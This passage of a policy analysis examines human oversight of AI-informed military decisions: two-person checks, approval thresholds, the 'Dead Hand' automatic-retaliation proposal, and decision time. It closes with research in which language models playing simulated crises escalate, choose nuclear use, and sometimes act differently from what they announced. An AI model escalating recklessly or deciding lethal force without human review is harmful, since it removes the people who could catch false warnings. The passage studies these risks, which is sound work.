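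Having three people review every target would take fewer staff than it might seem. If each person spent ten minutes per target, the work would take 1,000 hours. Over the 96 hours, that would require ten or eleven people at a time, or about 21 in two shifts. Even if each person spent an hour per target, about 125 people in two shifts could do it. A military that said it could not spare them for a campaign of this size would be choosing to use its staff elsewhere. The calculation applies to fixed sites such as bases, which planners can examine in parallel and in advance, but not to a crew with one minute to identify an incoming missile.

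Ritual approval, in which operators approve a target without examining it, is harder to prevent. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, write that American and Israeli operators have formal power to approve or veto each AI-generated target, but that this safeguard reportedly does not work as designed. They blame the incentives and political choices around the software more than the software itself. Their evidence comes largely from investigative reporting and legal analysis, so it can't show how often ritual approval happens.

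Software design can make approval easy. The New Yorker reported that one person needed four clicks in Maven to go from identifying a target to destroying it, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). If a second person had to repeat the procedure, a strike would take eight clicks, but neither person would have to open a recent satellite image. At a Washington hearing in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

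A signer also needs the right to stop the process without asking a superior. On American aircraft carriers, even the most junior sailor on the flight deck may halt flight operations if they see a danger. Officers praise sailors who do so in good faith, even if the danger turns out not to be real. Intelligence staff could have a similar right to pause a boarding or a planned strike for a fixed time while someone re-examines the evidence. A pause disrupts an operation less than a veto, so people should be more willing to use it.

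Challenge review assigns people with no stake in a conclusion to question it. After Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in 1973, Israeli military intelligence created a small department to argue against its prevailing assessments. The department still existed when Hamas surprised Israel in October 2023. That failure does not prove the idea worthless, since nobody counts the mistakes such a department prevents. But commanders can read a dissent and carry on, and a reviewer who could pause an operation would be harder to ignore. The reviewer would also need access to the raw material behind the finished report.

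### The European Union's two-person check

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, a civilian law, requires more than one person to check remote biometric identifications, such as when software picks out a wanted person's face from camera footage of a crowd. Once the Act's rules for these high-risk systems apply, an organisation may not act on an identification until at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. They must have the necessary competence, training and authority, according to the text reproduced by Blue Note Logic, a compliance software firm.

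The rule has three features that most military sign-offs lack. It applies to a particular piece of machine-generated information, not just to the action that follows. It requires verification as well as approval. The two people must also do this separately, which should prevent one from simply adding a name below the other's.

But it does not require separate evidence. Two officers who compare the same blurred image with the same database photograph may make the same mistake. In the earlier example, two independent reviewers miss 4% of errors, but if they share a source of error half the time, they miss 12%. A military version would be stronger if one person checked the image and the other checked something else, such as whether the wanted person was known to be in another city.

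The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the rule would not have applied to the Chinese ship or the school in Minab. Governments may also drop the two-person check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These are the civilian uses most like military ones, since officials may detain people based on a match.

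The Act provides a different safeguard for live facial recognition by police. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 35* reproduces the passage, which calls for prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority, except in urgent cases. The judge or authority approves the use of the system to look for someone, but does not check whether the software later picks out the right person.

### Proposals since 2025

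Most American bills on military AI would require senior officials to approve a system before anyone uses it. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced in June, would cover AI that combines intelligence or recommends targets for lethal operations. One official, at least as senior as an under secretary of defence or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, would have to approve each application in writing before deployment. The bill also calls for procedures to send uncertain or anomalous outputs to another person for review. A false statement presented confidently might never reach that person, because neither the software nor the analyst would have flagged it as uncertain.

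Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* comes closer to requiring two people for an individual action. If an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system could not complete an attack within its assigned time, area and set of targets, it would have to stop until both an operator and a commander had evaluated the problem. But a strike on a wrongly identified building could stay within all those limits, in which case the bill would not require this evaluation.

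Schiff's bill also requires three senior defence officials to verify jointly that a system meets its safety requirements, before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous systems, which attack only targets that a person has selected, are exempt from this review. Through joint verification, the officials could discover that a system has been badly tested, but not that a particular database entry is ten years old.

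Rosen and Anderson-Samways go further than either bill in one respect, because they want human operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of targeting. This would put several checks between the software and the strike. They do not say that different people should do these reviews or that each review should draw on different evidence. If the same analyst reviewed a target three times, or three analysts read the same entry, the reviews could still fail as a single check would.

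Just Security's July 2026 survey of the Senate proposals and both chambers' draft defence bills describes no requirement that two people approve each AI-informed action. No armed force appears to have announced such a requirement either, though classified procedures may contain one. Ordinary targeting already involves intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander, but they answer different questions. For example, a lawyer may correctly find that it is lawful to strike a naval barracks while relying on the intelligence staff to establish that the building is a naval barracks.

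## Escalation thresholds and which actions need higher approval

A defence minister cannot approve everything an armed force does, so junior commanders decide routine matters themselves. When an action crosses a line called an escalation threshold, they must refer it to a higher authority for approval.

Governments can set the threshold for higher approval in several ways. The simplest is by the kind of action, so that a captain may follow a ship but must ask before boarding it. Another is by whose property or forces are involved, since seizing a neutral country's ship could bring a new state into a war. A government can also require higher approval for actions that would probably kill many civilians or that nobody can undo, and for decisions based on intelligence that is weak or comes from a particular kind of source.

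Only the evidence threshold deals directly with false information. Commanders apply the other thresholds using the same intelligence that may be wrong. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American air commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes and got approval for all of them, The New York Times reported that July. But planners who thought the school in Minab was a naval building would have expected few civilian deaths there, so a rule like this would not have required senior approval for the strike.

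### Rules of engagement and self-defence

Armed forces set many of these thresholds in rules of engagement, orders about when and how units may use force. They are partly meant to avoid "undesired escalation", such as pushing a potential opponent into defending itself, according to *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in a US Army handbook for military lawyers.

The American standing rules date from 2005 and were still current in 2020, according to the handbook. The Department of Defense (2023) has released a partly declassified copy. Commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a superior has restricted it or reserved the decision. Numbered "supplemental measures" adapt the rules to a mission. The defence secretary must approve measures 001 to 099, the heads of the major commands control 100 to 199, and lower commanders can use the rest, mainly to restrict their own forces.

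The published parts set several kinds of threshold. The secretary must approve offensive information operations that would affect foreign safety or navigation devices in peacetime. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff reviews plans to deceive an enemy if they could significantly affect a country other than the target. In space, forces should prefer local, temporary and reversible effects, and should avoid interfering with another nation's ability to detect missile launches. A government whose warning satellites suddenly stopped working might conclude that an attack was coming.

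The rules on unidentified aircraft come closest to setting an evidence threshold. Forces must use any available means to identify such an aircraft, including radio, flight plans and its radar track. If that fails, a pilot should fly close enough to look at it when feasible. When evidence is weak, the rules therefore call for further checking rather than approval from a more senior officer.

None of these thresholds limits self-defence. A unit commander may always respond with force to a hostile act or to "hostile intent", meaning the threat of imminent force. People at any level may judge whether force is imminent from the facts they know at the time, and under the rules imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". Commanders at sea and in the air may use intelligence to judge intent. If an AI system wrongly reported that an approaching boat was about to attack, a captain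 could fire without higher approval.

If crews had to get higher approval before firing in self-defense, people would die whenever the warning of an attack was right. But letting crews fire without it means that higher approval offers no protection in some of the worst cases. The crews that shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988 and the British Tornado in 2003 both believed they were under attack, so a rule requiring the president to approve attacks on allied or civilian aircraft would not have stopped them.

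Identification matters even more once a government has declared an enemy force hostile. According to the handbook, units may then attack members of that force simply because they belong to it, even if they have done nothing threatening. If software mislabels a fishing boat as an enemy patrol boat, behaving peacefully will no longer protect it.

Ministers approve the rules of engagement for British operations, though forces keep the right of self-defence whatever those rules contain. On 2 May 1982, during the Falklands War, the submarine HMS Conqueror was following the Argentine cruiser General Belgrano outside the exclusion zone Britain had declared around the islands. The submarine's rules did not allow an attack there, but the task force commander, Rear Admiral Sandy Woodward, ordered an attack anyway. Headquarters cancelled the order and put the question to ministers, who changed the rules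 the same day. Conqueror then sank the cruiser, killing 323 people.

After ministers had agreed, but before the attack, Conqueror reported that the cruiser had turned back towards Argentina. Headquarters did not pass the report it received on to ministers. British commanders maintained that the turn made no difference because the ship was still a threat, and they may have been right. Even so, the people with the authority to decide did not know about the turn, and the submarine's crew did.

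### The law of boarding foreign ships

Article 92 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea normally gives a ship's flag state, the country that registered it, exclusive jurisdiction over the ship on the high seas. Article 110 allows a foreign warship to board without that state's consent if there is reasonable ground to suspect that the ship is engaged in piracy, slave trading or unauthorised broadcasting, has no nationality, or is hiding that it has the same nationality as the warship. Other treaties can add grounds for boarding. The United States has not joined the convention but accepts these rules as customary law.

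Carrying parts for a nuclear weapon is not one of the grounds for boarding a ship. In December 2002, Spanish forces acting on American intelligence boarded the So San, a ship sailing from North Korea without a flag, and found Scud missiles hidden under sacks of cement. The intelligence was correct, and the ship's apparent lack of nationality justified the boarding. But Yemen had bought the missiles, no law prohibited the sale, and the United States let the ship go.

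The convention also entitles the ship to compensation for any loss or damage if the suspicions prove unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify them. Compensation may satisfy a shipowner, but it will do little to calm a government whose sailors have been held at gunpoint.

A state that suspects a ship's cargo can ask the flag state for permission to board. The United States has agreements with Panama, Liberia and several other countries that speed up these requests for suspected shipments of weapons of mass destruction, but not with China. Asking Beijing about the ship in 2026 might have warned the crew, but it would also have given people who could produce the shipping documents a chance to answer the claim about the cargo. If a Chinese company had registered the ship in Panama, as some do, Panama's consent would have been legally enough, though probably not politically.

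War gives the fighting states wider powers. The San Remo Manual of 1994, an unofficial restatement of the law of naval warfare that many navies consult, distinguishes between enemy and neutral merchant ships:

| Merchant ship | Main grounds for boarding without the flag state's consent | What the intelligence must get right |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign ship in peacetime | Suspected piracy, slave trading or lack of nationality | The ship's conduct or registration |
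| Enemy ship in wartime | It belongs to the enemy | The ship's nationality or ownership |
| Neutral ship in wartime | Suspected contraband or breach of a blockade, for example | The cargo and its destination, or the ship's route |

Contraband means goods ultimately bound for enemy territory that could be used in the war. A navy may capture most enemy merchant ships whatever they carry, so a chatbot's mistake about the cargo would make little legal difference. But the cargo could be the only reason for boarding a neutral ship, and the same mistake could make that reason invalid.

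This is a good argument, besides the diplomatic one, for requiring higher approval before boarding a third state's ship. An enemy already at war has fewer ways to escalate over one more captured freighter, whereas a neutral state may have warships nearby and has not yet decided whether to fight. The decision to board a neutral ship also depends more on intelligence that may be false. Without knowing where the Chinese ship was heading, nobody outside government can tell whether the contraband rule would have applied even if the report had been true.

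The American rules set a high threshold for the action itself. Within the Defense Department, only the secretary may approve maritime interception operations, because these can infringe on freedom of navigation. The published sentence does not distinguish between enemy and neutral ships. It also leaves unclear whether the secretary must approve each boarding or can approve a whole campaign and leave the choice of ships to a lower commander. The list of interception measures might settle that question, but officials blacked it out.

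The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that American special operations forces had boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean the previous month and seized military-related cargo on its way from China to Iran. No account of the 2026 operation reports whether Hegseth had approved the boarding.

### Cyber operations and their changing approval rules

The effects of an offensive cyber operation, which breaks into computers to spy on, disrupt or destroy them, are much harder to limit than those of a boarding party, which affects one ship. In June 2017, Russian military hackers spread the NotPetya malware through Ukrainian accounting software. It spread to company networks around the world, crippled the Danish shipping firm Maersk and even hit the Russian oil company Rosneft. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. An official asked to approve an operation like this could not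 have judged the expected harm from the list of intended targets.

American presidents have repeatedly changed who must approve cyber operations. A 2012 directive by Barack Obama required the president's specific approval for any reasonably likely to have significant consequences. In 2018, Donald Trump replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which let the Pentagon start cyber operations without prior White House approval, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. The Biden administration began a review of these powers. Trump's second administration also planned to re-examine NSPM-13, according to a Nextgov/FCW report excerpted in Briefly's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*. The memorandum is classified, and no outcome of the re-examination is public.

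Supporters of delegation argue that a way into an enemy network may disappear before a committee in Washington can meet. Opponents argue that officials outside the military are more likely to know what else an operation could damage, including an ally's network or another agency's source.

In August 2026, Trump extended offensive operations to private companies working under government control. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) sets up a programme against foreign criminal groups, run by one director from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security. The directors must review every proposed operation and approve it in writing before a company acts. The arrangement resembles the approval process under NSPM-13, according to the law firm Wiley's *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*.

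The directors may not approve an operation that would probably kill or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to a use of force or armed attack under international law. This threshold is clear and based on expected harm, but the public text does not identify who, if anyone, may approve operations beyond it.

The programme's treatment of evidence is more worrying. The programme may target only groups that are not part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under its direction, so a gang that a foreign government directs only part of the time would qualify. Officials must also assume that a group meets this condition unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. Suppose analysts think there is a 40% chance that a foreign intelligence service runs a gang of hackers. That is hardly clear intelligence, so the gang would still count as criminal, and two programme directors could approve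 an attack on what might be a government operation. Doubt about who the target is does not raise the level of approval, as it would under a cautious rule.

Other parts of the memorandum reduce this danger. The directors must coordinate operations with the State Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and a classified annex governs how officials confirm that a target is criminal. A company that finds its activity going beyond what the directors approved must stop and report it. This is sensible when nobody can fully predict the effects, although malware that spreads by itself may keep spreading after the company stops.

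Coker (2026), in *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*, reported warnings about escalation and blaming the wrong party. A week after the memorandum, Clarke, Daskal and Kelleher (2026), in *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime*, noted that key details were still undecided. The directors had until 11 October to agree on operating procedures.

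### Should machine-generated evidence raise the approval level?

None of these published rules depends on whether a machine produced the evidence. A government could, for example, require a commander who can normally approve an action alone to seek higher approval if the case for it rests on machine-generated information.

The main argument for referral is that a finished report can leave out a chatbot's part in it, as the Chinese ship report did. A referral would delay the action and make somebody write down where the conclusion came from. It would also alert the officials who answer for the diplomatic consequences to the risk.

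The first difficulty is that almost all intelligence now involves some AI, if only to translate a call or sort a batch of photographs. In the earlier illustration of 300 threat assessments a day, suppose AI contributed to 90% of them. If senior officers had to spend ten minutes reviewing each of those 270 assessments, the reviews would take 45 hours a day, and officers would soon approve them without reading them.

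A workable rule would have to be much narrower. It could cover only conclusions that a model drew, that no independent source supports, and that would lead to action against another state's ships, territory or networks. If that described 1% of the assessments, there would be three referrals a day, taking half an hour. But someone would have to decide which conclusions a model drew, and it is often unclear whether a model has summarised an intercept or interpreted it.

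The rule would also give staff a reason to hide their use of AI. An analyst who expects disclosure to delay a report by a day can retype the chatbot's answer without mentioning the chatbot. Suppose models produce 100 false findings in a year. If analysts only have to note AI use on the report, they might disclose it for 90 of them, and readers might catch a third of those, or 30. If disclosure triggers a referral, analysts might disclose it for only 50, and the more careful review might catch 60% of those, also 30. The stricter rule would catch no more errors, and the number of false findings circulating as if people had produced them would rise from 10 to 50.

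Automatic provenance records would remove most of this temptation, but they would not help if an analyst used a commercial chatbot on a personal phone.

Some designers would instead send findings to a superior when the system's own confidence in them is below a threshold such as 90%. This works only if the scores are well calibrated, meaning that findings scored at 95% are right about 95% of the time. If 1,000 findings scored at 95% were right only 80% of the time, 200 would be false instead of the expected 50, and none would go to a superior because they all scored above the threshold.

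Chuan Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that the image-recognition networks of the time were poorly calibrated, and often more confident than accurate. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the training that turned GPT-4 into an assistant had worsened its calibration. Newer models may do better, but testers would have to confirm this on military material. Even a score that was accurate in peacetime might become unreliable once an enemy began planting false evidence. A fixed cut-off also gives a commander in a hurry an incentive to rerun the query until the score is high enough.

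A more basic objection is that sending a doubtful finding to a general does not ensure that anyone reads the manifest. The rules on unidentified aircraft suggest a better approach, because they require a closer look before anyone uses force. For a ship, that would mean delaying the boarding until someone had checked the original documents. The defence secretary's approval would still be worth having for the separate question of whether boarding a Chinese ship was worth the risk if the finding was true.

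### Evidence thresholds in public rules

Governments have previously based thresholds on the quality of evidence. Obama's 2013 guidance for counterterrorism strikes outside active war zones required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilians would be killed or injured. Trump loosened the policy in 2017, and Biden tightened it in 2022. CBS News reported in 2025 that Trump had rolled back Biden's limits. These rules concerned how certain officials were, regardless of whether a person or a machine supplied the information.

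The closest American precedent for AI was the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It sorted uses of AI by risk, prohibiting some and requiring extra safeguards for others that it called "high-impact". But such categories apply to a general use of AI, such as helping to identify targets, and an individual finding does not go to a higher authority under them just because a model produced it.

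Even that framework has probably lapsed, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump issued on 5 June, rescinded the Biden memorandum that the framework accompanied, along with its "associated guidance". That would also end the requirement to warn readers about analysis based solely on AI, unless an agency has kept it in its own rules. The new memorandum holds commanders and agency heads accountable for the lawful use of AI, but its public text sets no approval level for action based on AI-derived intelligence. The American privacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the new memorandum gives agencies little guidance on how to protect rights and civil liberties.

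No public document shows that any state requires higher approval because evidence came from a machine. This is weak evidence that no such rule exists, because the documents most likely to contain one are secret. They include the American interception measures, NSPM-13, the annex to the August cyber memorandum, and a classified annex on AI that NSPM-11 required by 3 September. Commanders' orders for particular operations are also usually secret.

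Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy who knew exactly what evidence would lead to a boarding could avoid producing it or fake it. But the Pentagon has already published the sentence that reserves approval of maritime interception for the defence secretary, while keeping the tactics secret. It could also disclose whether a person must check a model's conclusion before a boarding, without revealing what counts as enough evidence.

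## Decision time and the case against mandatory human checks

It takes hours to check a model's conclusion before boarding a ship. Opponents of mandatory checks argue that armed forces often have only minutes or seconds, and that a force that stops to check may lose to one that doesn't. This objection is hard to answer when a weapon is already in flight, but much easier to answer when the target is a cargo ship.

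### The case for speed

Missile defence is the argument's best example. *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) analyses interceptors in orbit that would hit a missile while its engine is still burning. The defence could fire 45 seconds after the missile's launch if it took no time to decide. Allowing 30 seconds for a decision, which is too little time for anyone to review the evidence properly, would delay firing until 75 seconds after launch. By then, a solid-fuel missile would have travelled about 70 km and be 40% of the way through its burn, leaving far fewer places to intercept it.

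Speed can also decide a fight between armies. Suppose both sides move their guns every ten minutes. An army that needs five minutes to find and hit a gun will usually destroy it, while one that needs fifteen will hit an empty field. If the faster army added a ten-minute check, it would lose its advantage. American officials make a similar argument for AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of CNN's reporting. They say AI speeds up decisions about what to strike and which forces to move, and that the United States must not fall behind if it has to face China.

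Human reviewers also make mistakes and can stop a correct decision. For example, a fleet's defences might raise 1,000 alarms, 990 for real missiles and 10 for harmless objects. A reviewer who catches eight of the false alarms but wrongly holds fire on 5% of the real missiles would prevent eight mistaken shots and let about 50 missiles through, leaving the fleet worse off than with no reviewer.

AI might catch false alarms that people miss. Software could quickly compare a flash on a satellite image with the position of the sun and the clouds, a check that might have exposed the Soviet false alarm of 1983. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, add that autonomous systems could give leaders a clearer view of an opponent's forces and reassure them that no surprise attack was under way. These possible benefits are a good reason to add software to the warning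 process, but they don't by themselves justify removing the officer.

The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, made speed its general policy in the AI Acceleration Strategy of 9 January. In the memo, Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which usually means how well an AI system does what people intend. He wanted the newest AI models in use within 30 days of public release. He also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by law, and listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove obstacles.

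Most of the memo is about adopting software quickly, which is different from making each decision quickly. A navy could install a new model within a month and still spend a day checking its conclusions before boarding a ship. But fast adoption can weaken checks, because staff who have just learned how one model fails may soon have to work with another. Hegseth ordered measures of deployment speed, usage and effect on missions. The closest to a measure of accuracy is a benchmark for "model objectivity", which he introduced in a passage against ideological "tuning".

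### Which actions cannot wait

Automatic fire is easiest to justify against incoming missiles, because a missile may arrive before a human check is finished and a mistaken shot at empty sky usually uses up only an interceptor. Even so, firing at the first opportunity can be a mistake. *Space-based Missile Defense* points out that a missile travels less than 10 km between 30 and 45 seconds after launch, so the defence would know little about its type or destination. It could waste one of the very few interceptors in the right place on a missile that posed no serious threat.

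A defensive shot can also kill people if the target turns out to be an aircraft, as happened with Patriot missiles in 2003. The argument for automatic fire is therefore stronger in airspace that friendly and civilian aircraft don't use.

When a state attacks another state's territory or forces, the risk of waiting depends mostly on whether the target will get away. A mobile missile launcher may leave within minutes, but planners have time to look at a recent photograph of a fixed building, such as the school in Minab.

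At 15 knots, a cargo ship takes six hours to cover 90 nautical miles, a distance that a naval helicopter can fly in well under an hour. A navy that can follow the ship can board it after someone has read the manifest. Waiting would matter more if the ship was about to enter a port or another country's waters, or if the crew might throw the cargo overboard. Before letting a commander skip a check, superiors could ask what would be lost by waiting, and by when. If the ship will reach port at 18:00, the staff have a reason to hurry, but they also know how long they have to check.

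### The half-hour of a missile attack

Nuclear warning leaves much less time to decide. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (Wright and Fetter, 2026) gives a timeline for an intercontinental ballistic missile attack on the United States. The table lists these times, with a rough estimate of where AI could help.

| Minutes after launch | What happens | Could AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the rocket's heat | No |
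| 1 to 4 | Staff work out the launch site, missile type and path | Yes |
| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are, and commanders get a briefing | Partly |
| 4 to 9 | Staff notify the president and connect advisers to a conference | Very little |
| 9 to 10 | The head of Strategic Command presents the threat and options, and recommends one | Partly |
| 10 | Radars detect the warheads, and warning teams confirm the attack | No, the warheads must first come into view |
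| 10 to 17 | The president discusses the response with advisers | Only by cutting the discussion |
| 30 | Warheads explode | No |

The president has about seven minutes in this timeline. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, gives a limit of "at most twelve minutes". Sending out the order and launching the missiles takes some of the remaining time, about two minutes for those in silos.

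The longest step before the president's discussion is the five minutes spent getting people on the line, which faster software can't shorten. Suppose AI cuts the analysis from three minutes to one, so that the briefing ends at minute 8. The president gains two minutes, but they come before the best check against a false alarm, because the radars still can't detect anything until minute 10.

According to Wright and Fetter, current doctrine allows the United States to launch its silo missiles on warning only if both satellites and radars have detected the attack. As long as officials keep that rule, the president can use the two minutes only to think and ask questions. If they dropped it because the software seemed reliable, the president could use that time to launch earlier on weaker evidence. Whether AI gives leaders more time to deliberate therefore depends more on this rule than on the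 software's speed.

A missile from a nearby submarine leaves less time because it can arrive in 15 minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. If warning and briefing still took ten minutes, the president would have five minutes before the first explosion, and less than that to decide.

A fractional orbital bombardment system puts a warhead into a low orbit and brings it down before it completes one. In Wright and Fetter's example, the warhead arrives in 20 minutes. Radars detect it only at minute 15, and staff can't accurately predict its target until minute 18. Wright and Fetter think the United States would still have time to order a response, so an attacker couldn't count on preventing one. They are more worried about warheads disguised as satellites, which might give only a few minutes' warning. Countries that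 feared such an attack might shorten their decision times in a crisis, which would make a mistake more likely.

### A proposal for automatic retaliation

Lowther and McGiffin (2019) took the speed argument furthest in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They argued that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles could leave a president with at most six minutes, too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and send the order. They therefore proposed that the president decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack, and that an AI system detect the attack, select the matching response and direct the forces.

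The name comes from Perimeter, a Soviet system that Lowther and McGiffin believe Russia still operates. Soviet leaders were to activate Perimeter only if they feared losing control of their forces. According to the journalist David Hoffman, a small crew in a bunker still had a role in the launch. The American system would go further, because it would choose the response based on its own assessment of the incoming attack.

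Lowther and McGiffin compared this with three alternatives:

- building forces that could survive a surprise attack and then retaliate
- striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent
- placing missiles close to rivals, so that they had equally little time and might agree to arms control.

Their claims for AI are more modest than the title suggests. They wrote that AI might reduce the time problem "to a small degree", and that a system can't learn nuclear war through repeated play the way a computer learns the board game Go. They also said their main concern was not which option the United States chose.

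Critics responded quickly. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) compared the proposal to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which an automatic Soviet device destroys the world. *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) replied in the same publication that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue".

The strongest objection to automatic retaliation is that it would remove the people who might recognise a false warning. A president who decides on Monday how to respond to 200 missiles can't know then whether a warning on Friday will be real. In 1979, officers checked an alarm by telephoning the satellite and radar crews, who had detected no launch. An automatic system would need to make the same check without relying on the data that caused the alarm.

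The need for such a system is also doubtful. The United States has hundreds of missile silos, bombers that can disperse, and submarines that an enemy can't find, and Wright and Fetter consider it extremely difficult to imagine an attack that would destroy most of them. An attack on the leadership is more worrying, because as few as five warheads might be enough. But the government can reduce that danger without letting software decide, by moving the president or a successor to an aircraft or bunker during a crisis. No American government has adopted the proposal, and the promises made since 2022 have been to keep humans in control.

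### Crises played by language models

Researchers have tested how language models behave in simulated crises, partly because officials may ask the models for advice in real ones. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early experiment. In each game, one of five models played all eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

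Those models are long out of date, and small changes to the set-up can alter the result. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the experiment with a small model from the French company Mistral. Asking the model to think about ways to de-escalate before acting reduced the average escalation score by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by up to 48%. They concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature, but they tested only one model in one scenario, with ten runs for each change.

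#### Comparison with human experts

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same simulated crisis to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to three OpenAI models. An American carrier group faced Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Players first set rules for a new AI weapon, then responded after it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5 and the experts chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about equally often. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

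The results were mixed, although later summaries sometimes say that the models were simply more aggressive than the experts. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon choose targets. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to the models' choices, and the discussions the models wrote were unrealistically harmonious. A commander who used such a model to rehearse an argument among advisers would probably miss the disagreement, which is the most useful part.

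#### Deadlines and nuclear use

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

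Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. It crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of its appearances in open-ended games and in all of its appearances in games with a deadline. It reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because the simulation randomly replaced its choice with a more extreme one. Payne included these accidents to represent technical failures and misunderstandings, and the opponent couldn't tell they were accidents.

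*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) found a similar pattern in 320 simpler games. War broke out in 65% of the ordinary games and in every game in which the models knew play would end after ten rounds. War was less common when the models could communicate, breaking out in 42.5% of games.

These deadlines differ from a president's seven minutes because they did not reduce the models' time to think. The models did know that the game would soon end and that nobody could punish their last move. The scenarios also varied with the deadlines, so Payne could not fully separate their effects. His rules may also have encouraged escalation, because the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory.

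The same model can look reckless or restrained depending on the design of the test. In Touchent (2026), *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, a model advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game, when a launch guaranteed victory and the opponent couldn't retaliate. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs in every version. In Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to escalation questions. Neither figure shows how often GPT-5.2 would generally recommend a nuclear strike.

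Even the language a model reasons in can affect whether it launches. When Touchent told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason in English about a game it was already winning, the model launched in 93% of runs. It launched in 37% when it had to reason in Japanese, with the prompt still in English. A user could therefore make a model more cautious, as Elbaum and Panter did, or unknowingly make it less cautious.

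Jensen and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, collecting about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 scenarios written by experts. On the escalation questions, each model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of its answers, and the choice was nearly always a threat. The average was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in nuclear policy, and the researchers had no human answers for comparison.

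When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, the model chose a nuclear option in some answers but not in others. An officer who asks once could therefore receive a different recommendation from the one the same model would give a minute later. Asking several times would reveal the disagreement, though a model can also give the same bad advice every time.

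#### What the games cannot show

None of these experiments shows what a real government would do. Leaders have allies, voters, generals and families, and they know they might die in the war they start. Perry World House (2026), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that AI's effect on armed forces depends more on their organisations than on the abilities of any one model. A staff that asks hard questions may reject a reckless recommendation, while a moderate one may do harm if it rests on a false report.

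The games also provide little evidence about catching false intelligence, because players mostly have to decide what to do in a given situation, not whether the situation is real. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their multiple-choice questions offered no way to ask for more information. A model taking their test could not have re-examined an intelligence report and found out how it had been produced, which is what stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship.

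### Deliberate delay

Leaders could also respond to short decision times by reducing the need to decide quickly. The most far-reaching way is to give up launch on warning, the option of firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. The United States keeps this option, which it calls launch under attack, largely because its silos are fixed targets. NTI notes that a president can't cancel a launch order after discovering that the alarm was false.

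A state that gave up the option would "ride out" an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, says this would give the president more time to understand events and reduce the risk of retaliating against a false alarm, but it also says any nuclear explosion on American soil would be catastrophic. That is true, but launching early wouldn't stop the warheads already on their way. It could only let the United States use missiles that those warheads would otherwise destroy, and perhaps hit enemy missiles not yet fired.

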